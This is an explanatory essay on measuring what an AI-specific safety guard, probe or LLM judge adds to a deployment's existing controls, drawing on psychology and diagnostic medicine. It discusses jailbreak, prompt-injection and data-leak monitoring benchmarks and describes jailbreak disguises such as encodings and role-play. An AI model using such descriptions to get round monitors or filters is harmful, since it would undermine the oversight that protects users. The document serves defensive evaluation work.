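# Measuring what an AI-specific safety control adds to the controls already in place

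## What it means for a safety control to add value

A safety control is any mechanism meant to prevent or detect harm from an AI system. A company that offers an AI model to the public normally runs several controls at once, so anyone who proposes another has to say what it would add. Its incremental value is the improvement from adding it to the existing controls. For a control that blocks harmful requests, this means counting the harmful requests it stops that the existing controls would have let through.

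That count is hard to find in published results, which mostly describe a control by its own error rates. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for example, describes a control that screens traffic to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in production use, and reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. Those rates are good, but a deployer cannot work out from them how much harm the control prevented, because the model behind it might have refused some of the dangerous requests anyway, or an older filter might have stopped them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests seven defences stacked around a language model, concludes that "a stack whose members were each evaluated alone has no measured robustness."

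### Generic and AI-specific controls

Many of the controls around an AI model would also be used with any other software, including limits on who may use the system, logs of what users do, and pattern rules that block input with known signs of abuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of these generic controls and is now adapting it to AI. Its draft outline for predictive AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers systems that forecast machine breakdowns or screen job applicants. The outline assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has put NIST's standard "moderate impact" set of controls in place. The controls it then tailors to AI come from the same general catalogue: least privilege (each user and program gets only the access its job requires), event logging, input checks and output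 filters. Since October 2026 the project has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

NIST is concerned here with cybersecurity rather than harmful answers, but its starting assumption applies to both. An organisation considering a control made for AI probably already has a good deal of ordinary protection running. How much is an open question, and NIST asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an organisation can be presumed to have.

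An AI-specific control is one built specifically for AI models. One common kind is the guard, a separate model that reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. The model it protects is called the target model. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses three guards with openly available weights, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which range from 2 to 20 billion parameters and differ substantially in accuracy. Guards mostly read the user's request and the model's final answer. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, there had been little research on how well guards detect unsafe content in the reasoning that some models write before answering. Two other kinds of control are the probe, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), and the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model instructed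 to grade requests or answers.

The existing stack is everything already working in a deployment, whether generic or AI-specific. It includes the target model's own refusals, which evaluators easily overlook. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guarded system's refusals come partly from the guard and partly from the model, but published results credit all of them to the guard. The generic baseline, by contrast, is whatever a deployer could have without the new control. It may be ordinary security measures or a simple substitute, such as a classifier that counts words or a general model with a short prompt.

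### The basic measures of accuracy

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its operator runs a new guard over one day's traffic without letting it block anything, then determines which requests were actually harmful. Four counts describe the result.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 950 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) |
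| Guard does not flag | 50 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of harmful cases in real traffic: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Medicine calls it prevalence.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the control flags. Here it is 950 / (950 + 50), or 95%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity. Some benchmarks instead report the share that the control misses. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, reports a "bypass rate", the fraction of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervenes.

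The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the control flags, which here is 9,990 / (9,990 + 989,010), or 1%. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus this rate, or 99%.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 8.7%. Recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the table, but positive predictive value uses both, so it depends on the base rate. Because harm is so rare here, most flags are false alarms even though the guard wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred. The same applies to medical tests, and Merck Manuals' *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* tells doctors to consider how likely the disease was before the test as well as the test's characteristics.

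The four counts apply to only one setting of the guard. Many controls compute a score for each case and flag those that score above a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the guard flags more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones. This makes "more accurate" ambiguous. In material for an advisory meeting on diagnostic tests, CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, said that a test with higher sensitivity is unambiguously more accurate only if its specificity is at least as great. For example, a lower cut-off for fasting blood sugar will identify more people with diabetes, but it will also label more people without it as diabetic.

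AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score's performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) gives the area as the probability that the score correctly orders a pair made up of one case and one non-case. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect score would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing 0.5. A deployed guard runs at one threshold, so a high AUROC shows that good thresholds may exist, but not how many harmful requests the guard catches or how many harmless ones it flags at the threshold in use.

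### Incremental validity in psychology

All these measures describe a control by itself. Psychologists found such descriptions inadequate in the mid-twentieth century, when employers and clinics were adopting aptitude tests and personality questionnaires. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace how the field responded. In 1957 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser suggested that a new test for selecting staff should add to the predictions an employer could already make with the best available methods. In 1963 Lee Sechrest named this requirement incremental validity. He argued that a test intended for practical use has to predict better than the information people routinely collect anyway, not just better than chance.

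Sechrest required a psychological test to improve, at a minimum, on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. He also asked that it improve on simpler and cheaper tests. Lewis Goldberg later challenged test publishers on this second requirement, comparing commercial personality inventories with free ones he had put on the internet. His early results showed no clear advantage in validity for the commercial inventories, although buyers might still want them for their scoring software or reference samples.

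Paul Meehl argued in 1959 that an improved prediction should lead to something useful for the person being assessed, such as a more effective treatment. Jerry Wiggins warned in 1973 that an improvement found at one base rate may not hold at another, and that a real improvement can be too small to justify the price of the test.

Psychologists agreed that a test should be judged by what it adds to existing information, but they gathered little evidence. When Howard Garb reviewed the clinical research in 1984, he could include only 32 studies, and many common tests had never undergone this comparison. The results were mixed. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, improved prediction in some settings, but videotapes of an interview added nothing for assessors who had the transcript. Nearly twenty years later, Hunsley and Meyer judged that most of applied psychology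 had still made little systematic effort to measure what tests add. Personnel selection was the exception, which they attributed to clear outcomes (job performance and retention) and to employers' financial stake in the results. In a 1998 review of research in that field, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported that tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.51 with job performance, and that adding a sample of the actual work raises the combined correlation to 0.63. For an employer who already uses the ability test, the work sample therefore adds 0.12 to the correlation.

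### The same question in medicine

Doctors usually take a patient's history and do a physical examination before ordering more invasive or expensive tests. Moons and Grobbee (2002), in *Diagnostic studies as multivariable, prediction research*, use the exercise stress test for coronary artery disease as an example. The test's value is how much it changes the probability of disease that the doctor has already estimated from the history and examination. They add that the test's sensitivity and specificity don't show this.

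In an early demonstration, McNeil, Hessel and Branch (1976) measured what successive tests added to the detection of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in young patients who had chest pain on breathing. They treated any one suspicious finding as a positive result, much as a layered defence does. History and physical examination detected 80% of the embolisms. Adding a chest X-ray raised the figure to 95%, and adding a lung scan raised it to 100%. The scan, the most specialised test, therefore added five percentage points of sensitivity, but its main benefit was higher specificity, because it helped doctors clear patients who had no embolism. A guard could similarly reduce false alarms if it reviews the existing stack's flags before they affect the user, but not if it can only add blocks of its own.

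Solo scores can also put candidates in the wrong order. Moons, van Es and colleagues (1999), in *Redundancy of single diagnostic test evaluation*, studied 140 patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism whose lung scans had been inconclusive. Judged alone, an ultrasound of the legs looked far better than a chest X-ray, since 71% of patients with a positive ultrasound had an embolism, against 33% of those with a positive X-ray. The researchers then built a statistical model from the history and physical examination, which every patient gets first, and added each test to it in turn. The AUROC was 0.75 for history and examination alone and rose to 0.81 with either test. The sample is too small to establish that the two tests are exactly equal, and patients with inconclusive scans are a selected group. Even so, ultrasound's large lead over the X-ray disappeared when each test was added to the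 history and examination.

Moons, de Groot and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the added value of a diagnostic test or marker*, explain that history, examination and tests partly convey the same information, so what each test can add depends on the results that came before it. The same test can therefore be worth more in one place than in another. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, examined a blood test for latent tuberculosis as an addition to the older skin test. Vaccination against tuberculosis after infancy can trigger false positives on the skin test, so they assumed its specificity was 96% to 99% for health workers in India, where people are vaccinated once, at birth, and 55% to 65% for a Portuguese group with many later vaccinations. What the blood test adds depends on how well the skin test performs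 and how common the infection is, so it can differ between two such groups even if the blood test works equally well in both.

In their simulations, a second test with lower sensitivity and specificity than the first still had some incremental value. A control that performs worse than those already in place in a direct comparison may therefore be worth adding.

### The new guard beside the existing stack

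The invented service's existing stack of controls, which includes the target model's refusals, stops 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests each day and wrongly flags 1,998 harmless ones. Every request falls into one of four groups, depending on whether only the stack, only the guard, both or neither flags it.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 890 | 990 |
| Existing stack only | 10 | 1,008 |
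| New guard only | 60 | 9,000 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 988,002 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The guard alone has higher recall than the stack, 95% against 90%. But the stack already stops 890 of the 950 harmful requests that the guard flags each day. If the operator adds the guard and blocks whatever either one flags, the number of harmful requests stopped rises by 60 a day, from 900 to 960.

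## Choosing what the new control is compared with

The gain of 60 harmful requests stopped per day applies if the operator adds the guard to the existing stack. If the operator replaced the stack with the guard, the gain would be 50, because the guard alone stops 950 harmful requests a day and the stack alone stops 900. The two calculations use the same guard and traffic but different comparators, meaning the arrangements against which an evaluator measures the new control.

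### Replacement, triage and add-on

Medical researchers choose a comparator for a new test by first deciding where in the clinical pathway the test will go. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) uses a classification that Patrick Bossuyt and three co-authors published in 2006. A replacement test takes the place of an existing one, perhaps because it is more accurate, cheaper or less invasive. A triage test comes before the existing test and determines which patients go on to have it. An add-on test follows the existing test to make the whole sequence more accurate. A test can also start a new pathway, such as screening for a disease that nobody screened for before, and it is then compared with no testing.

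AI safeguards can have the same roles. A new guard is a replacement when a company drops its old moderation filter and uses the guard instead. A low-compute probe is used for triage when it runs on every request and sends only suspicious ones to a slower LLM judge. A guard is an add-on when it can block whatever the filter and the target model let through. The counts from the invented service give a different result for each role.

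| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stack alone | 900 | 1,998 |
| Guard replaces the stack | 950 | 9,990 |
| Guard added, and either can block | 960 | 10,998 |
| Guard first, stack checks only what it flags | 890 | 990 |

As an add-on, the guard stops the most harm, but the service then blocks more than five times as many harmless requests as before. With the guard as a triage step, the service catches ten fewer harmful requests than the stack alone and halves the false alarms, and the stack examines only 10,940 requests a day instead of a million. Running the guard second, only on requests the stack flags, would give the same 890 catches and 990 false alarms, because in either order the service blocks only what both flag. The guard would then process just 2,898 requests a day.

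The replacement and triage figures are somewhat artificial because an operator cannot simply remove or bypass the target model's own refusals. A real replacement would swap one filter for another and leave the refusals in place, so its gain would depend on how much the refusals catch without the old filter.

A control's role also determines how accurate it has to be. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30%. It could still be useful, because it would spare 30% of healthy patients further testing and miss one sick patient in a thousand. A replacement should normally be at least as good as the old test on both measures, and substantially better if it costs much more. Add-on tests generally need higher specificity than triage tests, because a positive result late in the process may lead straight to a treatment with serious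 side effects.

They recommend fixing the minimum acceptable values before the study begins, and illustrate this with rules for diagnosing bacterial sore throat in children. About 35 of every 100 children with a sore throat have the bacterial infection. A rule with 85% sensitivity would lead to antibiotics for about 30 of them. The researchers who tested the rules wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. That allowed at most 10 prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, which required a specificity of about 85%. None of the rules met both targets once the researchers took statistical uncertainty into account. An operator could set a limit for a guard in the same way. If the operator would accept at most 5,000 additional wrongly blocked requests a day, the guard in the example fails as an add-on because it adds 9,000.

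### Weak baselines in heart-risk research

Cardiology shows what can happen when many research teams choose their own baseline. The Framingham risk score, published in 1998, estimates a person's risk of coronary heart disease from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. *Assessment of Claims of Improved Prediction Beyond the Framingham Risk Score* (Tzoulaki, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis, 2009) reviewed 1,908 articles that cited the original paper and found 79 that compared the score alone with the score plus new predictors. These 79 studies tested 86 different predictors, and 63 of the studies (80%) claimed an improvement.

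In 49 studies (62%), the researchers calculated or used the score in a way its developers had not proposed. Some added or dropped risk factors, some grouped a continuous score into a few categories, and 23 used variables that supposedly corresponded to the score instead of calculating it. About half of the studies never examined coronary heart disease, the outcome the score was built to predict. The reviewers call such a baseline a "straw-man", which even a mediocre new predictor can beat.

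Gains were larger where the baseline did worse. Across 88 comparisons that reported both AUROCs, the correlation between the Framingham score's AUROC and the improvement from adding a predictor was −0.57. Improvements of 0.05 or more appeared only where the score alone had an AUROC of 0.72 or less. Part of this correlation could arise because the gain is the new AUROC minus the old one, so chance error that lowers the old one also raises the gain. But the correlation was still −0.47 when the reviewers replaced the baseline AUROC with the average of the two, which reduces that problem.

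Careless calculation of the score does not by itself explain the pattern. The score's median AUROC was higher in analyses that departed from the published method (0.77) than in those that followed it (0.66), possibly because some teams had refitted the score to their own patients. The quality of reporting was more clearly related to the gain, which had a median of 0.002 where researchers documented the AUROC analysis adequately and 0.010 where they did not. In fifteen studies, researchers tried several ways of modelling the new predictor but presented results for only one.

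*A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* (Pang, Pilkington and colleagues, 2018) found a similar relationship, with a correlation of −0.46, in 35 studies that added heart scans to the Framingham score. In these studies, heavily altering the score did go with a weaker baseline (a median AUROC of 0.64, against 0.70 with minor changes) and larger gains (0.07 against 0.05). All 35 studies reported some benefit from at least one scan measure.

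An AI developer can create an unfairly weak baseline in the same ways, for example by testing an old filter on a type of attack it was never built to catch, or by leaving the filter's threshold where another customer set it.

### Three versions of the existing model

Even an impartial evaluator has to decide whether to update the baseline before adding the new test. In *Incremental value of a new risk predictor*, Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) tried three options when measuring what D-dimer, a blood test, adds to a model that predicts deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein). When they kept the model's original weights, D-dimer raised the AUROC by 0.085. When they refitted the weights to the new patients before adding D-dimer, the gain was 0.082. When they also allowed old predictors to be dropped, and repeated the selection with D-dimer among the candidates, the gain was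 0.080.

The direction of the effect makes sense, because an outdated model makes errors that almost any new information can correct. Its size is less certain. Schuit and colleagues report 95% intervals of roughly −0.01 to 0.18 for all three gains, so the differences between the gains are tiny compared with the uncertainty.

Each of the three options suits a different decision. A deployer that will leave its old filter untouched should compare the guard with that filter as it is. One that could retune the filter should do so before measuring the guard, or it may pay for a guard to correct a bad setting. Suppose the operator in the example updates some stale pattern rules, and the existing stack then catches 25 of the 60 harmful requests that only the guard had flagged. The guard's increment falls from 60 to 35, although the guard hasn't changed. Rebuilding the whole stack from a pool of old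 and new controls answers the broader question of which combination works best, and that combination may not include the guard.

### Comparators for an AI control

Several comparators are available to anyone evaluating an AI-specific control, and a gain over each has a different meaning.

| Comparator | Meaning of a gain over it |
|---|---|
| Target model's own refusals | The control stops harm that the model would otherwise have done |
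| Pattern rules | The control catches harm without a known signature |
| Word-count classifier | The control uses more than the vocabulary of a request |
| General model with a short prompt | Special training or design was worth the effort |
| Ordinary security controls | The control reduces harm that access limits, logging and similar measures leave |

Some probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Evaluators also need to compare such a probe with a plain probe trained on the raw activations from the same examples. Otherwise, they can't separate the value of the autoencoder from the value of having any probe.

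Ordinary security controls are the hardest item to specify, since organisations differ in what they run. NIST's overlays for AI, which start from its general catalogue of controls, could eventually give evaluators a common baseline. In January 2026 NIST planned separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, and aimed to issue the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. After its January update, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), listed a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but no overlay. An overlay prescribes controls and does not estimate how much harm each one prevents, so a deployer that adopted one would have a well-defined baseline but would still have to measure what an AI-specific control adds to it.

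### Specialised detectors against prompted general models

A general model with a short prompt is an easy comparator to set up, and it has outperformed several commercial products. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five specialised tools against six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The general models received a few lines of instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. The benchmark, BELLS, had 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 adversarial ones (jailbreaks), which disguise a request with encodings, role-play or similar tricks.

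The researchers ranked the systems with a single score:

score = ¼ × recall on disguised harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on direct harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A tool that flagged everything, or nothing, would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. All six general models ranked above all five specialised tools, but the lowest-ranked general model, Mistral Large, scored 0.825 against 0.820 for NVIDIA's NeMo, a difference well within the margin of error. NeMo is also only arguably a specialised tool, since the version tested was an elaborate prompt around GPT-3.5. The other four specialised tools scored between 0.646 and 0.810.

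Some of the specialised tools were tested on tasks they were not designed for. LLM Guard, for instance, flagged none of the direct harmful prompts in nine of eleven categories, because the component tested is designed to detect jailbreaks. This result matters to a customer who plans to use the tool as its only filter, but much less to one who wants to add it to a model that already refuses direct requests. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage, because the researchers had used it to label the prompts initially.

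The same study gives a reason to treat a model's refusals and its judgements as separate comparators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a prompt it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as benign in about 30% of cases, and Mistral Large did so in over 50%. Asking the target model to classify each request before answering could therefore add protection without adding a new model.

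One reader of the blog version of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* pointed out that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computing bill of a large deployment. The reader also said that prompted models tend to flag requests with only a far-fetched link to harm. The benign prompts in BELLS, such as asking what to do about a snake bite, may have been too innocent to reveal this tendency. The researchers replied that a smaller model could monitor a larger one for perhaps 10% extra cost, but they had not tested this.

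*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark that compared 33 systems from 17 developers, had more mixed results. In screening ordinary requests for harmful content, the specialised guard Qwen3Guard reached 94.9% recall with no false positives, and the general model gpt-oss-120b reached 93.5% with 0.3% false positives. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but the guard took 0.19 seconds per request and the general model took 0.72. A deployer choosing a content filter would now have reason to prefer the specialised guard for its speed.

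General models did better on jailbreaks. Their median false positive rate on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless cases. How much this matters depends on who sends such requests. A commenter on the earlier study argued that ordinary users don't write jailbreaks, so blocking all of them does little harm. The researchers answered that fiction writers sometimes use similarly convoluted prompts.

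Specialised tools had their clearest advantage in detecting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. PIGuard caught 92.1% of cases with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, Waibl and colleagues had prompted the general models to look for harm rather than injected instructions, and they acknowledge that a suitable prompt might narrow the gap.

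### A 20-line program against nine language models

Sometimes the right comparator is simpler than any language model. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) built a task in which a monitor reads one exchange and decides whether an assistant has given a customer somebody else's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value is the wrong kind of data for the request. For example, a customer who asks for a delivery address might receive the blood type "O+". A 20-line program that checks the value against a list for the requested field scored 100% in balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity). Nine language models acting as monitors averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

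The obvious complaint is that the program contains the lists and the models did not have them. Xu answers it with a bound on what any monitor can achieve. Let TV, the total variation distance, measure how far the exchanges with a leak differ statistically from those without one. It is 0 if the two kinds look identical and 1 if they never overlap. No monitor that reads a single exchange can have a balanced accuracy (BA) above ½ + ½TV. If TV_H is the part of the difference that a monitor with only general knowledge could detect, the distance from a perfect score splits into three terms:

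1 − BA = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

These are, in order, the error no monitor can avoid, the error from missing knowledge, and the error from poor use of the knowledge available. Anyone who knows what an address looks like can tell that "O+" isn't one, so TV and TV_H are both 1, and the models' whole shortfall of 39.1 points comes from poor use of knowledge. In a control experiment, Xu made leaks recognisable only to someone who knew how the test had been generated. The bound was still 100%, but the program fell to 50.0% and the models to 49.8%.

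This is a good defence of the lists, but the program also had the advantage of being written to look for a specific fault. When Xu added one sentence to the models' prompt, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The missing instruction therefore accounted for most of the original gap. The remaining 16 points are unexplained, and newer models than those tested (the strongest were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) might not show them. The comparison is still useful to a deployer. If leaks of this kind are the concern, the short program catches them all at almost no cost, and adding a language model would catch nothing more. Neither can detect plausible-looking leaked values from a single exchange.

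### Rules for a fair comparison

The new control and its comparator should have the same information. In Xu, the nine models scored about 50% when they were given a single exchange and a rule for comparing two runs, and had to imagine the second run. With the same rule, they scored 90.0% when they received an actual second run of the request, made with the other customer's data changed. If an evaluator gave the second run to only one of two monitors, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect that extra information.

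The new control and the one it is compared with should also act at the same moment. A filter on requests has to act before the target model has written anything, whereas a guard on answers can use both the request and the answer. Waibl and colleagues therefore score the two positions separately. Timing matters even more with AI agents, because a control that runs on a finished transcript may detect an action too late to prevent it.

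The guard and the comparator should be tuned in comparable ways. If developers choose the guard's threshold on a sample of real traffic, they should choose the comparator's threshold on the same sample, which should exclude the test cases. If the comparator is a prompted model, evaluators should try a few prompts for the task. The prompt-injection result and Xu's extra sentence both suggest that an evaluator who skips this step may mistake the effect of a poor prompt for an advantage of the specialised tool. Setting both systems to the same false positive rate before comparing their recall also helps, since otherwise the one that flags more will tend to look better.

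Finally, the evaluator should report the computing cost and how the requests were processed. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 per 1,000 requests when it processed them one at a time, about twice as much as gpt-oss-120b at $0.064. Processing requests in batches reduced Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.004. A report that gave only one of Qwen3Guard's two prices could therefore make it look either more expensive or cheaper than gpt-oss-120b.

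Developers of new controls may object that a critic can always build a baseline strong enough to erase a control's gain, for example by running the largest available model several times on every request or by writing a rule after seeing the test cases. A baseline can also be too strong by accident. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, apparently because another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%.

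An evaluation can leave out baselines that no deployer could realistically have used, such as a rule written with knowledge of the test cases, or a monitor that doubles the computing bill when the control being tested is a cheap probe. It should still include a strong baseline that is affordable. If a short prompt or a 20-line program does the same work within the same budget, the deployer should use it, however little effort it took to write. An evaluator can deal with most disputes over baselines by reporting two increments, one over the current stack and one over that stack plus the best simple addition that fits the same limits on time and cost. A guard that adds 60 catches to the current stack might add only 20 once a well-prompted general model is in place, and a deployer deciding whether to buy it needs both numbers.

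## Statistics that measure the increment

After choosing a comparator, an evaluator estimates the increment and its margin of error. The calculation depends on what the controls produce. A table of counts is enough for controls that give only a verdict (flag or no flag). Scores allow finer comparisons but create more opportunities for error.

### Two verdicts on the same requests

In the invented service, the existing stack and the new guard both judge the same 1,000 harmful requests.

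| | Guard flags | Guard does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Stack flags | 890 | 10 |
| Stack does not flag | 60 | 40 |

If the guard is an add-on, only the bottom row matters. The stack lets 100 harmful requests through and the guard flags 60 of them, so its conditional recall (recall counted only on the harmful cases that the stack lets through) is 60%. The recall of the combination follows from it:

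combined recall = stack's recall + (1 − stack's recall) × conditional recall = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.96

The two solo scores are not enough to calculate the 60%. A guard with 95% recall misses 50 of the 1,000 requests. Its conditional recall is 50% if the stack also misses all 50, and 100% if the stack catches them all. The 60% is also less certain than the solo recall because it depends on only 100 requests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

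The usual significance test for paired verdicts is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 930 requests on which the two controls agree and looks at the 70 on which they disagree. If the guard and the stack had the same true recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the split should be close to 35 and 35. The actual split is 60 and 10. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

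(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 35.7

If the guard and the stack had equal recall, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the guard's recall is almost certainly higher. On the harmless requests, the guard alone flags 9,000 and the stack alone flags 1,008, and the same calculation shows just as clearly that the guard raises more false alarms.

McNemar's test is useful for deciding whether to replace the stack with the guard, but it can mislead an operator who wants to add the guard to the stack. Suppose each had caught 60 harmful requests that the other missed. The test would show no difference in recall, yet adding the guard would still stop 60 more harmful requests. When either control can block a request, adding one can't reduce the number of harmful requests caught, so the operator needs to know the size of the gain and the number of extra false alarms.

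### Adding a score to a model

When both controls produce scores, an operator can combine them instead of blocking whenever either one is high. The standard method is to fit two logistic regressions, which estimate the probability p that a request is harmful. One uses only the existing filter's score s, and the other also uses the guard's score g:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁s

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁s + b₂g

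Statisticians call these models nested, because the first is the second with b₂ set to zero. Fitting a model means choosing the weights that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible, and that maximum probability is the model's likelihood, L. The likelihood-ratio test asks whether the guard's score raises L by more than a useless score would:

LR = 2 × (log L with g − log L without g)

If the log-likelihood is −405.5 with the guard's score and −412.0 without it, LR is 13.0. If the guard's score added no information, LR would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples, so 13.0 indicates that the guard's score carries information that the filter's score lacks. The test does not show whether that information is worth having, because with a million labelled requests even a score that adds very little would pass.

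Researchers therefore usually report the change in AUROC as well, and this is often disappointingly small. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, use a formula that helps to explain why. If scores follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions with the same spread in both groups, the best weighted sum of them has

AUROC = Φ(√(D/2))

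where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the squared distance between the average harmful and the average harmless case, measured in standard deviations. When signals are independent within each group, their contributions to D simply add up. A new signal whose averages lie 0.6 standard deviations apart always adds 0.36 to D, but the effect on the AUROC depends on the baseline.

| Baseline AUROC | AUROC with the new signal | Gain |
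|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.164 |
| 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.053 |
| 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.020 |
| 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.007 |

The signal is equally informative in every row. A strong baseline already ranks most pairs of cases correctly, which leaves few for the new signal to correct. A gain of 0.007 over a strong baseline may therefore come from a better guard than a gain of 0.05 over a weak one.

Real signals are rarely independent, and correlation can make a signal useful even if it performs poorly alone. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) describes earlier findings of larger gains from such a marker when it correlates strongly with the standard one. Suppose a filter's score drifts upwards with the length of a request, and length has nothing to do with harm. Length alone then has an AUROC of 0.5, but a model that includes length can subtract the drift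 from the filter's score. By the same formula, a signal with an AUROC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the baseline score would raise a baseline AUROC of 0.841 to 0.876, which is more than the informative signal in the table achieves. A developer who screens candidate signals by their solo scores would discard this one.

### One test or two

Testing a new predictor in a regression and testing the change in AUROC often seem to give conflicting results. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a heart disease study in which the blood marker interleukin-6 was significant when added to the regression (p = 0.03), but the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not. In a prostate cancer study, body mass index had a p-value of 0.001 in the regression and 0.6 for the change in AUROC.

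The usual test for a difference in AUROC, DeLong's test, divides the difference by its estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. Vickers and colleagues checked it on 2,000 simulated datasets of 500 patients for each of many settings. When the new predictor was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should, but DeLong's test did so at most 0.6% of the time, which made it far too strict. When the new predictor was useful and independent of an equally strong old one, the likelihood-ratio test detected its contribution in 90.5% of simulations and DeLong's test in 35.9%.

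DeLong's test fails here because the researchers fitted and compared both models on the same data. If the new predictor is useless, the two models are almost identical, and the distribution of the difference between their AUROCs is concentrated near zero with a tail to the right, whereas the test assumes a symmetrical bell curve.

Vickers and colleagues conclude that the regression test and the test of the change in AUROC address the same hypothesis, that the new predictor adds no information to the old ones, so requiring significance on both only makes a real improvement harder to detect. They recommend testing the predictor once, in the regression, then describing the change in AUROC without a significance test, and finally examining the effect on decisions.

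Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration replied that the simulation had misused DeLong's test, which was designed to compare two finished models on independent test data. In simulations of that situation, its false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%. The likelihood-ratio test gives too many false positives in small samples. When they used it to test a useless sixteenth marker, the false-positive rate was 10.3% with 90 patients and fell to 5.5% only with 960 patients. They add that this regression test shows whether a marker adds value, while a comparison on independent data also estimates how much.

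The criticism of the simulation is correct, but the practical advice of Vickers and colleagues still mostly holds for anyone who fits and compares models on the same dataset. Deployers often don't do this. If a vendor supplies a finished guard and the deployer fixes the rule for combining it with the existing controls before testing, DeLong's test on fresh traffic is valid. Some medical researchers apply DeLong's test to nested models, as in the heart-imaging study *Perivascular fat attenuation index improves the identification of functional myocardial ischemia*.

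### Net reclassification and integrated discrimination

Frustration with small changes in AUROC led Michael Pencina and colleagues to propose two new measures in 2008. The net reclassification improvement (NRI) starts from risk categories, such as low, medium and high, and counts how many people change category when the new predictor joins the model:

NRI = [P(up | case) − P(down | case)] + [P(down | non-case) − P(up | non-case)]

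An added predictor should move cases into higher risk categories and non-cases into lower ones. The Net Reclassification Improvement (NRI) adds the net proportion of cases that move up to the net proportion of non-cases that move down. Mühlenbruch, Kuxhaus and colleagues (2015), in *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement*, added family history to a German risk score with five categories, using data on 21,846 people, 727 of whom developed diabetes. Among cases, 18.43% moved up and 12.24% moved down, a net improvement of 0.0619. Among non-cases, 12.22% moved down and 8.43% moved up, a net improvement of 0.0379. The NRI was therefore 0.0998.

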